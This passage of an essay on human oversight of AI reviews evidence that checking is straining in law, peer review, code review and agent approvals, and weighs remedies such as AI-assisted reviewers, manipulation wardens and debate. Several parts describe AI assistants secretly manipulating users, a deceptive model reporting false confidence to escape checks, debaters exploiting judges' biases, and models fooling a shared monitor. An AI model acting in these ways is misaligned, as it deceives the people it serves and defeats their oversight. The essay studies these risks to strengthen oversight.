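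| Medical diagnosis | 2025, when a study reported skill loss in colonoscopy | Doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% | Knowledge, through lack of practice |
| Papers submitted to journals and conferences | Reviews written soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 | Chatbots wrote or heavily altered 6.5% to 16.9% of review text at some AI conferences | Volume |
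| Software changes | Second half of 2025 | At one company, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68% | Volume |
| AI agents' requests to act | 2026 | Users approved 97% of requests, and testers caught 13.6% of dangerous ones | Attention |

All five kinds of checking ran into trouble within about three years, and in four of them the obstacle seems to be time, volume or attention rather than knowledge. This looks a lot like a broad wave, but the rows measure very different things, and some are weak evidence of what evaluators can do.

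### Invented citations in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief that cited cases an AI system had made up. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls it the first high-profile case of its kind. The judge attached one of the invented cases to his ruling as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal research services, then copied its full text into their databases, with links to other invented cases, and removed it within a few days.

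Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on AI-invented material. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,398 by early May 2026. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, put the total at 2,184 in October. It counted 4 American entries involving a lawyer in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 465, a little over twice the 2025 figure. That is much slower growth than in 2025, when the count rose almost fifteenfold.

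Few of these errors were hard to catch. Of the 50 most recent decisions in the May copy of Charlotin's database, 47 involved an invented source or a false quotation, and only one involved nothing worse than a misdescription of a real case. Looking up a case to see whether it exists takes a minute or two and hardly any legal skill. In *Mata*, the judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "acts of conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court. A lawyer's failure to open a cited case is not evidence that the lawyer was unable to check it.

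Ignorance of the risk is not a good excuse either. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders on AI use, formal ethics opinions and training courses. About 60% of the American cases involve people representing themselves, who have less training and may lack access to a legal database, but that still leaves hundreds of lawyers.

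Nearly every entry also records a successful check, because a judge or an opponent noticed what the filer had missed. The worrying entries are those where the decision-maker failed too. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on four nonexistent cases. In May, Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order in a case where the database lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI. A higher court eventually caught the mistake in both cases.

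### Peer review

Evidence on peer review is more limited and mostly concerns how reviewers work rather than what they miss. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang and colleagues (2024) used changes in word frequency to estimate that chatbots had written or substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at several AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline, which suggests that reviewers turned to chatbots when they were short of time.

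The same method showed no clear rise in the reviews for the Nature family of journals. Those reviewers had access to the same chatbots and presumably have the same attention spans, so the difference must come from something else, such as workload, habits or how familiar AI researchers are with chatbots.

Workload at the conferences has grown. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 12,343 papers in 2023 and 21,575 in 2025. AI may be adding to the strain on reviewers, but submissions had already doubled between 2017 and 2019, from 3,240 to 6,743, before any chatbot could write a paper.

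### Software review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record, which comes from a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

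By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the company's pull requests. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61. The company coped mostly by handing review to AI, and the share of pull requests reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

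The share of pull requests that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%, but the number they commented on rose because there were many more pull requests. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while silent approvals, in which a reviewer accepts a change without writing anything, roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review and to have approved everything beyond it without much scrutiny. Of the five records, this one comes closest to measuring a shared limit directly.

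It's much less clear that this did any damage. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests overall (2.6 times against 1.8), but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or new. They found no sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that their measures would miss many defects and outages.

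These numbers could mean that AI reviewers catch the mistakes people used to catch, or that mistakes are accumulating unnoticed. To find out which, the company could pay engineers to slowly review a few hundred merged changes chosen at random.

### Approval fatigue

Some AI agents ask a person for permission at certain steps of a task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of these requests, and defines approval fatigue as the point where "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving". By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

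A high approval rate alone proves very little, because if 99% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of them. It matters more whether people stop the dangerous ones. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

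An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that it had let through. Adding human approval to the automated check would therefore have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%, though human approval alone was still better than no check at all.

Anthropic was promoting the automated check when it published these results. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have checked requests less carefully than a programmer whose company's database was at stake. Part of the fall from 17% to 5% may be a selection effect, because people who click through requests quickly could be more likely to reach 50 of them.

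Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than caught mistakes. Still, the same people appear to think about a plan but stop thinking about individual commands after seeing many of them, as we would expect if volume wears down attention.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In an Anthropic study discussed by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Fatigue could explain the rise, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Some of them may have replaced useless approvals with a better kind of checking.

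### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that the way companies build and deploy agents makes this worse.

These records combine two separate problems, approval fatigue and skill loss. Fatigue sets in during a session and should ease after a rest, while skill loss builds up over months and takes practice to reverse. In the threshold model, fatigue lowers the ability that all evaluators share. Skill loss lowers the specialist margin, which could also bring failures in different fields closer together.

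Mitchell and colleagues cite stronger evidence for fatigue and misplaced trust than for skill loss. They describe developers who found approving an agent's steps stultifying. They also cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. For skill loss, they rely on older research on automation, a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, and the colonoscopy study. The essay study measured brain activity, and the colonoscopy study measured how well doctors find growths on their own. Neither measured how well anyone checks an AI agent, so the claim that overseers lose skill is a reasonable extrapolation.

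Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that a feedback loop could form, in which tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, developers treat the approvals as a sign of success, and training then produces agents whose summaries are even easier to approve without scrutiny. Wen and colleagues' experiment showed that rewarding approval can make errors harder to catch, but their evaluators weren't tired, and nobody retrained them or the model in a loop.

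Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that reading a search result is much easier than following an agent's plan while it runs, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The first point is convincing, but the second assumes that better agents are always harder to supervise, which needn't be true if they also make fewer mistakes.

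#### The colonoscopy studies

During a colonoscopy, AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In the 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, this share fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%, in procedures without AI after clinics had started using AI routinely. Two of the researchers told GI & Hepatology News that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

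A simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the mix of patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* therefore treats the result as a signal that needs confirmation.

A Norwegian trial did not confirm it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the doctors used AI, and counted the patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

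| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but it almost vanished once the analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors. A fall from 28.4% to 22.4% multiplies the odds of finding something by 0.73. The trial's 95% confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from 0.76 to 1.12, which narrowly excludes a loss of that size.

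The two studies could both be right. The experienced Norwegian doctors did only about 180 colonoscopies each with AI, and skills may take longer than that to fade. The studies also counted different growths. AI may even help trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had learned with AI did better when they later worked independently. This is weak evidence because the sample is so small, but the evidence so far doesn't support treating skill loss as a general law.

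### Three other explanations for the timing

**Shared products may explain the timing.** People could draft a legal brief with a chatbot in 2023. AI agents that could write most of a company's code arrived later, and at He and colleagues' company the share of AI-written changes rose fastest after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The dates in the table may therefore show when a useful product reached each field rather than when evaluators reached their limits. This weakens the case for a broad wave and equally weakens any case for staggered failure based on the gap between 2023 and 2026.

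He and colleagues faced a similar problem with developers who started using AI in different months, so they aligned each developer's record by month of first use instead of calendar date. Researchers could do the same with fields, counting from when AI writes, say, 10% of the work. If the share of errors that go undetected began to climb about a year after that point in law, medicine and programming, that would suggest a shared limit. If it took six months in law and four years in medicine, specialist knowledge, or at least a difference in how demanding the work is, would be a better explanation.

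Some users are careless, and access logs could help to separate neglect from inability. Legal research services can presumably tell whether a lawyer opened a case before citing it. If most lawyers who cite invented cases never searched for them, the problem is neglect. If lawyers open real cases, read them and still accept an AI system's wrong account of the ruling, they have reached a limit of attention or knowledge.

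Neglect isn't always separate from the shared limits, though. A lawyer who left citations unopened may have had three to check and a free afternoon, which leaves no excuse, or 300 and only an hour, which is too little time to open them all. The log would look the same in both cases, so it would need to be read alongside the number of citations and the time available.

**Courts and researchers report more.** In early June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases, Lexis had 889 and Westlaw had 797. The highest count is about a third higher than the lowest, though all three cover roughly the same thing. Westlaw has also created a category for lawyers' use of AI, which makes such decisions easier to find.

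More importantly, nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI. Suppose they filed 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in 2024 and 200,000 in 2025. The rate of cases would then have fallen from 0.14% to 0.10%, even though the number rose from 14 to 207, and lawyers' checking might have improved. A court could estimate the real rate by checking every citation in a random sample of filings each year, including those nobody has complained about.

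Random samples would also correct a bias in all five records. Failures of time and attention are easy to document because a missing case or an unread pull request leaves an obvious trace, but a failure of knowledge may leave none. If an AI system misjudges a subtle point of law and neither the lawyers nor the judge can tell, no database will list the error. This bias may be part of the reason time and attention dominate the table.

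### Where checking has held up or improved

The best evidence of improvement comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results of a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Half had their mammograms read with AI support, and half had the standard reading by two radiologists.

| | Standard reading | With AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
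| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.76 | 1.55 |

Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. The difference in cancers found between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial rules out a large increase. So a field can adopt AI in the same years as the courts did, cut the time people spend on checking, and get better results. Screening has advantages that most fields lack, including a narrow question, a standard procedure and a way to find out later which cancers people missed. But the trial had no AI-only group, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists were still improving on the AI.

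Human review has also held up in much of open-source software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Another person formally reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI involvement, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed that gap, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for it. Among contributors whom the paper calls fleet operators, the rate started at only about 50% and fell below 30%.

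These programmers do much the same kind of work as those at the company in He and colleagues' study, and have the same human limits, but the amount of AI work they review is very different. By the end of the period, at least 17% of the open-source changes involved AI, compared with about 90% at the company. The comparison is rough, because 17% is a minimum and a formal review can involve as little scrutiny as a silent approval. But it suggests that, even within a single field, when human review fails depends heavily on how much AI work an organisation sends to its reviewers.

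## Tests of ways to relieve the shared limits

The main reply to the broad-wave view is that if the same few limits hold back evaluators in every field, one remedy could help all of them. For example, a tool that kept track of a long report for its reader would help doctors, lawyers and programmers. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on research at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) used a picture much like Leike's graph and set the goal of making supervision improve along with the AI. But fields that rely on the same remedy could also lose it at the same time.

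### More time for each judgement

Many tasks are within human reach only if people spend enough time on them, but Leike's graph puts each task either within reach or beyond it. A programmer may not be able to tell in 20 minutes whether an AI-written change opens a security hole in a payment system, but she probably could after two days with the code, the tests and a log of everything the AI did. A project that produces a million such changes can't spend two days reviewing each one.

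Some AI safety researchers think that people will usually be able to check the work of early transformative AI if they have enough time. If they are right, oversight is a matter of degree. An organisation decides how much human time to spend on each decision, and more time lets people catch subtler problems. Scalable oversight then mainly has to reduce the time that good checking takes, rather than help people understand things they could never work out on their own.

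If larger models learn more from each example, as some evidence suggests, developers could also use the same amount of reviewers' time to train them on far fewer, much more careful judgements. In 2,000 hours, reviewers could make 6,000 judgements of 20 minutes each or 100 of 20 hours each. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to think a few judgements could accomplish a lot. It counts how many bits of a debate between two AI systems a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, and finds that very few can be enough even for complex questions. The result is about mathematical functions, though, and doesn't account for judges who get tired or are misled by a persuasive speech.

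Having people make fewer judgements, more slowly, works better in training than in everyday use. A developer training a model can choose which outputs to judge, but a hospital that thoroughly studies 1% of its AI treatment plans still uses the other 99% on patients without that scrutiny. Slower judgements can also delay an AI agent that has to wait for somebody to review its next step.

It is also unclear whether evaluators need more time. Twenty minutes of research per question didn't help the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second study improve on the AI's answers. Most of them had no specialist knowledge, so a longer deadline might not have helped either.

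### More reviewers

A second reviewer helps only by finding errors that the first one misses. Engineers met this problem in safety-critical software, where several teams write separate versions of a program so that one version can compensate for a fault in another. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models what happens when the versions fail on the same inputs.

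The same mathematics works for people. Give each error a difficulty θ, which is the chance that a reviewer misses it. If two similar reviewers work separately, the chance that an error gets past both is:

**P(both miss) = (average θ)² + Var(θ)**

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and all errors are equally hard to find, both will miss the same 4%. But suppose half the errors are hard, and each reviewer misses 40% of those and none of the rest. Each still misses 20% overall, but both miss 16% of the hard half, which is 8% of all errors. The extra 4 points are the variance in the miss rate across errors, and they appear even if the reviewers never talk to each other.

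The table shows how many errors get past everyone as an employer adds reviewers.

| Reviewers | All errors equally hard | Half missed 40% of the time, half never | One in five always missed, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3.2% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 20% |

In the last column, extra reviewers are useless. This case is a concern if all the reviewers trust the same confidently worded paragraph, or if they have all stopped concentrating by page 45.

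Reviewers with different weaknesses can do much better. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions that teams build by different methods, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. For two kinds of reviewer, A and B, the formula becomes:

**P(both miss) = (average θ of A) × (average θ of B) + Cov(θ of A, θ of B)**

The covariance is negative when A tends to catch the errors that B tends to miss. Suppose half the errors in a treatment plan are about drugs and half are about surgery. A surgeon misses 40% of the drug errors and none of the surgical ones, and a pharmacist does the opposite. Each misses 20% of all the errors, but together they miss none, while two surgeons would together miss 8%.

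So specialist knowledge also helps by making reviewers fail in different places. Improving each reviewer can undo some of this benefit. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions more alike. A hospital that trained all its reviewers on one checklist could have the same problem.

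Reviewers seem to share many of their errors. In a fact-checking experiment by Bridgers and colleagues, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. About five or six raters judged each sentence, and their majority view was right 80.6% of the time. If five people each had an independent 75% chance of being right, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. Combining the raters' judgments therefore improved accuracy only about a third as much as it would have if their errors had been unrelated.

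### AI help for the evaluator

The same experiment is the best evidence that AI help can keep human checking useful. Raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant that searched the web for evidence was right 87.7% of the time, well above even the majority vote. Letting people overrule it on every sentence would therefore have made the results worse.

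Bridgers and colleagues instead accepted the assistant's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and left the other 280 sentences to people. The assistant was right on 60.5% of those sentences and the raters' majority verdict was right on 71.3%, so the combination was right on 89.3% of the whole set.

They then tried showing raters different parts of the assistant's work. Search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict removed the benefit, because raters followed the assistant whether it was right or wrong. With evidence alone and a majority vote, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%, so people had improved on an AI system that was better at the task than they were.

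The assistant got about 236 sentences wrong. It was confident about roughly 125 of these, so nobody checked them, and they make up three-quarters of the errors left in the best version. The method therefore depends on the AI having low confidence when it is wrong, and a deceptive system could keep evaluators from checking a sentence by reporting high confidence in it.

The benefit also didn't last. When Bridgers and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who had more practice, unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quoted evidence no longer improved accuracy, and showing the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it.

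Other trials suggest that specialists gain less from AI help than outsiders do. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked experienced tutors and people with no tutoring experience to judge whether a tutor had praised a student well. The outsiders mostly followed the AI's advice and gained from it, while the experienced tutors often overrode correct advice. People using AI did better than people alone, but worse than the AI alone. Bridgers and colleagues mention a similar result for CriticGPT, a model that criticises other models' work. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but adding people brought no further gain.

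In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct assessments, so the break-even error rate is about 19%. The experts changed their own ratings only 17% of the time when the AI was right and 21% of the time when it was wrong, so its help could not make their ratings much better or worse.

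If AI help improves outsiders' checking more than specialists' checking, specialists' margins over outsiders become more similar across fields. Checking would then keep working for longer in every field, but the dates when it fails would usually be closer together.

#### A second AI that warns the user

How much an aid helps can also vary a lot by task. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions with AI assistants, some of which secretly tried to steer them to a particular choice. A second AI system, the warden, read the conversation and privately warned the user of possible manipulation. The warden was a weaker model than the manipulator, so this is a fair test of scalable oversight.

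| Decision | Fall in the manipulator's success rate |
|---|---|
| Choosing an investment fund | 45 points |
| Giving a coding agent access to files | 39 points |
| Choosing a strategy to pitch to a board | 38 points |
| Hiring one of two candidates | 19 points (could be chance) |

Overall, the manipulators' success rate fell from 65.4% to 30.4%. This is a large effect for a simple remedy, and it appeared in dissimilar tasks. The effect was smallest in hiring, which was also one of the tasks where the warden most often misclassified honest advice as manipulation.

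These false alarms matter because most assistants are presumably honest. People who had an honest assistant made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden. If a bad decision is equally harmful whether the assistant is honest or manipulative, the warden does more harm than good unless at least about one assistant in five is a manipulator (8.6 divided by 43.6). A bank might want a warden even if manipulators are rarer than that, since losing its customers' money to a manipulator is much worse than turning down some good advice.

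### Debate between AI systems

In debate, a second AI system has a reason to point out the first one's mistakes, whereas a single AI adviser can mislead people unchallenged. Recchia and colleagues' first study tested a simple form of debate, in which participants read a pair of AI-written arguments, one for each answer. The arguments clearly helped only when the model was wrong. Overall, participants who read them were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

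The arguments seem to have worked by making people defer less to the model. On average, an undecided person would have ended up about 74% sure of the model's answer after reading both arguments, compared with 83% without them. Like the other benefits of checking, this benefit would shrink if the model made fewer mistakes.

Full debates have had better results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked human judges to choose between a true and a false claim about an unfamiliar technology. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong claim half the time, left their accuracy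 roughly unchanged at 48.8%.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar contrast with claims about COVID-19. Among people who held mainstream scientific views, debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%.

However, improving people's judgement doesn't by itself make oversight work. Carro and colleagues also gave their pairs of claims to five commercial AI models, most of them clearly weaker than the debaters. Without seeing any debate, the models chose the true claim between 85% and 93% of the time. Accepting one model's answer would have been far more accurate than asking a human judge who had read a debate. The judges' scores are low partly by design, because so many of them started with false beliefs, but that is unlikely to account for all of a gap of nearly 30 points.

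Combining judges' votes helped more than having the judges talk. Carro and colleagues combined the votes of people who had read a debate, giving more weight to confident people, and group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate condition, judges discussed the debate for up to ten minutes, and their accuracy stayed at about 62%. If judges mostly pass on the same mistakes in a discussion, their judgments lose the independence that makes voting useful.

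Debate may be most useful to weak judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used AI models as judges, a weakened judge given one extra turn of rebuttal was nearly as accurate as a normal judge without it. If this holds for people, debate would help most in fields with small specialist margins. But Bridgers and colleagues' fact-checkers did neither better nor worse when they saw two opposing AI reports, perhaps because they ignored the reports.

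#### Persuasion inside the debate

People who judge debates are still susceptible to fluent argument. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as extra length, unnecessary jargon or logical fallacies. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Only 30% of participants could identify which side had used the style, and those who could were less likely to agree with that side.

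The order of speaking seems to have mattered more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The first speaker therefore won 63% of the time when right and 59% when wrong, so judges apparently responded far more to speaking order than to which side was telling the truth.

These figures shouldn't be taken too literally. The experiment used only four stories and kept the order of the sides fixed in each, so some of the effect could come from the stories themselves. Liu and colleagues also chose innocent suspects whom earlier readers had found suspicious, and kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. Still, a preference for the first speaker isn't specific to detective stories, so it could plausibly affect a doctor judging a debate about a diagnosis. Developers could cancel that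 bias by showing each debate in both orders to different judges, but they can't do this for biases they haven't discovered.

### When the assistants make the same mistakes

A hospital, a law firm and a bank might all buy help from the same few AI developers, and the threshold model shows what could follow. In the original example, checking fails after 1 year in programming, 2 in law and history, and 3 in medicine. Suppose all four fields adopt one AI assistant that adds 28 points to evaluators' capacity, which postpones each failure by two years. Halfway through the third year, a new AI model is released that can fool the assistant. Evaluators in programming, law and history can no longer cope without it, so checking fails in all three on the same day. It fails in medicine six months later. The assistant gave three of the fields extra time, but it cut the gap between the first and last failure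 from two years to half a year.

Using several assistants would prevent this only if they made different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI models from seven developers, mainly on whether one sentence follows from another. The paper estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

**n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)**

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges are equivalent to nine independent judges if φ is 0 and to only one if φ is 1. Kohli measured a φ of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Errors were nearly as correlated between models from different developers as between models from the same one (0.39 against 0.44). The best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better.

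By the same measure, ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent judges. That comparison probably favors people, because Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so a mistake shared by most of them would have been counted as correct.

Better models may not make AI judges' errors more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten AI judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that the most accurate models shared their errors even more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models are more likely to make the same mistakes. Using a different type of judge may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a judge of another type.

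Many of these errors are also of the more dangerous kind, in which a judge approves a wrong answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested AI judges in 20 combinations of models, tasks and formats. In 14 of them, at least 70% of the judges' errors were of this kind. A panel with that tendency would mostly fail by approving things it should reject.

Some evidence suggests that variety among judges helps. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges conflicting beliefs and had them discuss each debate. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed models and personas from 58.3% to 64.3%, but did not raise the accuracy of panels of copies of one model. In the uniform panels, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

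The Littlewood and Miller formula suggests that an AI assistant is better paired with a person than with another AI assistant. People in the fact-checking trial did better than the AI on the sentences where it was unsure, so people and the AI had at least partly different weaknesses. An assistant that made evaluators think more like itself would slowly remove that advantage.

### Debate rules that allow for human error

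Developers could design debates that tolerate people's mistakes instead of trying to remove them. In one proposal, an AI system called Alice argues that a statement is true and another, Bob, tries to refute it. They reduce the argument to narrow questions that a person answers. Bob may choose up to a small fraction, ε, of all questions and change the person's answers to them however he likes. If both sides play perfectly, Alice wins only with an argument that holds up whichever answers Bob changes.

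Suppose Alice argues that a treatment plan is safe. If her case depends entirely on one person's answer that a kidney test looks normal, Bob can win by changing that answer. If a second test and the patient's history each support the same conclusion, Bob has to change all three, and ε may not allow that many changes. The rule gives Alice a reason to use arguments that don't depend on any one human judgement.

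Bob's choice has to cover every question that could come up, so he can't write it out as a list. The proposal instead freezes a copy of Bob at the start and asks the copy about each question in turn. A sample of questions then shows whether the copy stays within ε. But the copy would need to have worked out much of the argument in advance, which may be too hard.

The researchers who proposed the rule also point out a more basic difficulty. Suppose people get 1% of ordinary medical questions wrong. Trained debaters could steer the argument towards the strange cases that make up that 1%. People would then be wrong about most of the questions they saw, even though their error rate on ordinary questions hadn't changed. Developers can see which questions a debate produces, but that doesn't tell them how often people get those questions wrong.

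Critics of the proposal have asked how to measure ε, since the questions that most need human judgement often have no known correct answers. One method is to give a sample of these questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, and see how often the ordinary answers were wrong. Another is to raise ε until the AI stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. The second method finds the largest ε that still allows progress, which could be well below the rate at which people make mistakes.

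An ε large enough to be safe could also make the rule too strict. For example, questions about a rare drug are a tiny fraction of all medical questions. If Bob can choose his set after hearing the debate's topic, he could change every answer about that drug, and Alice could never prove anything that depended on those answers.

The right ε would also differ between fields. The experts in *FindTheFlaws* missed about 2% of faulty programs but 18% of faulty sentences about law. If error rates on the questions in a debate differed as much, an ε of 5% would be enough for programmers but not for lawyers. The rule would then have to be much stricter in law, which would make it harder for Alice to win even when she was right.
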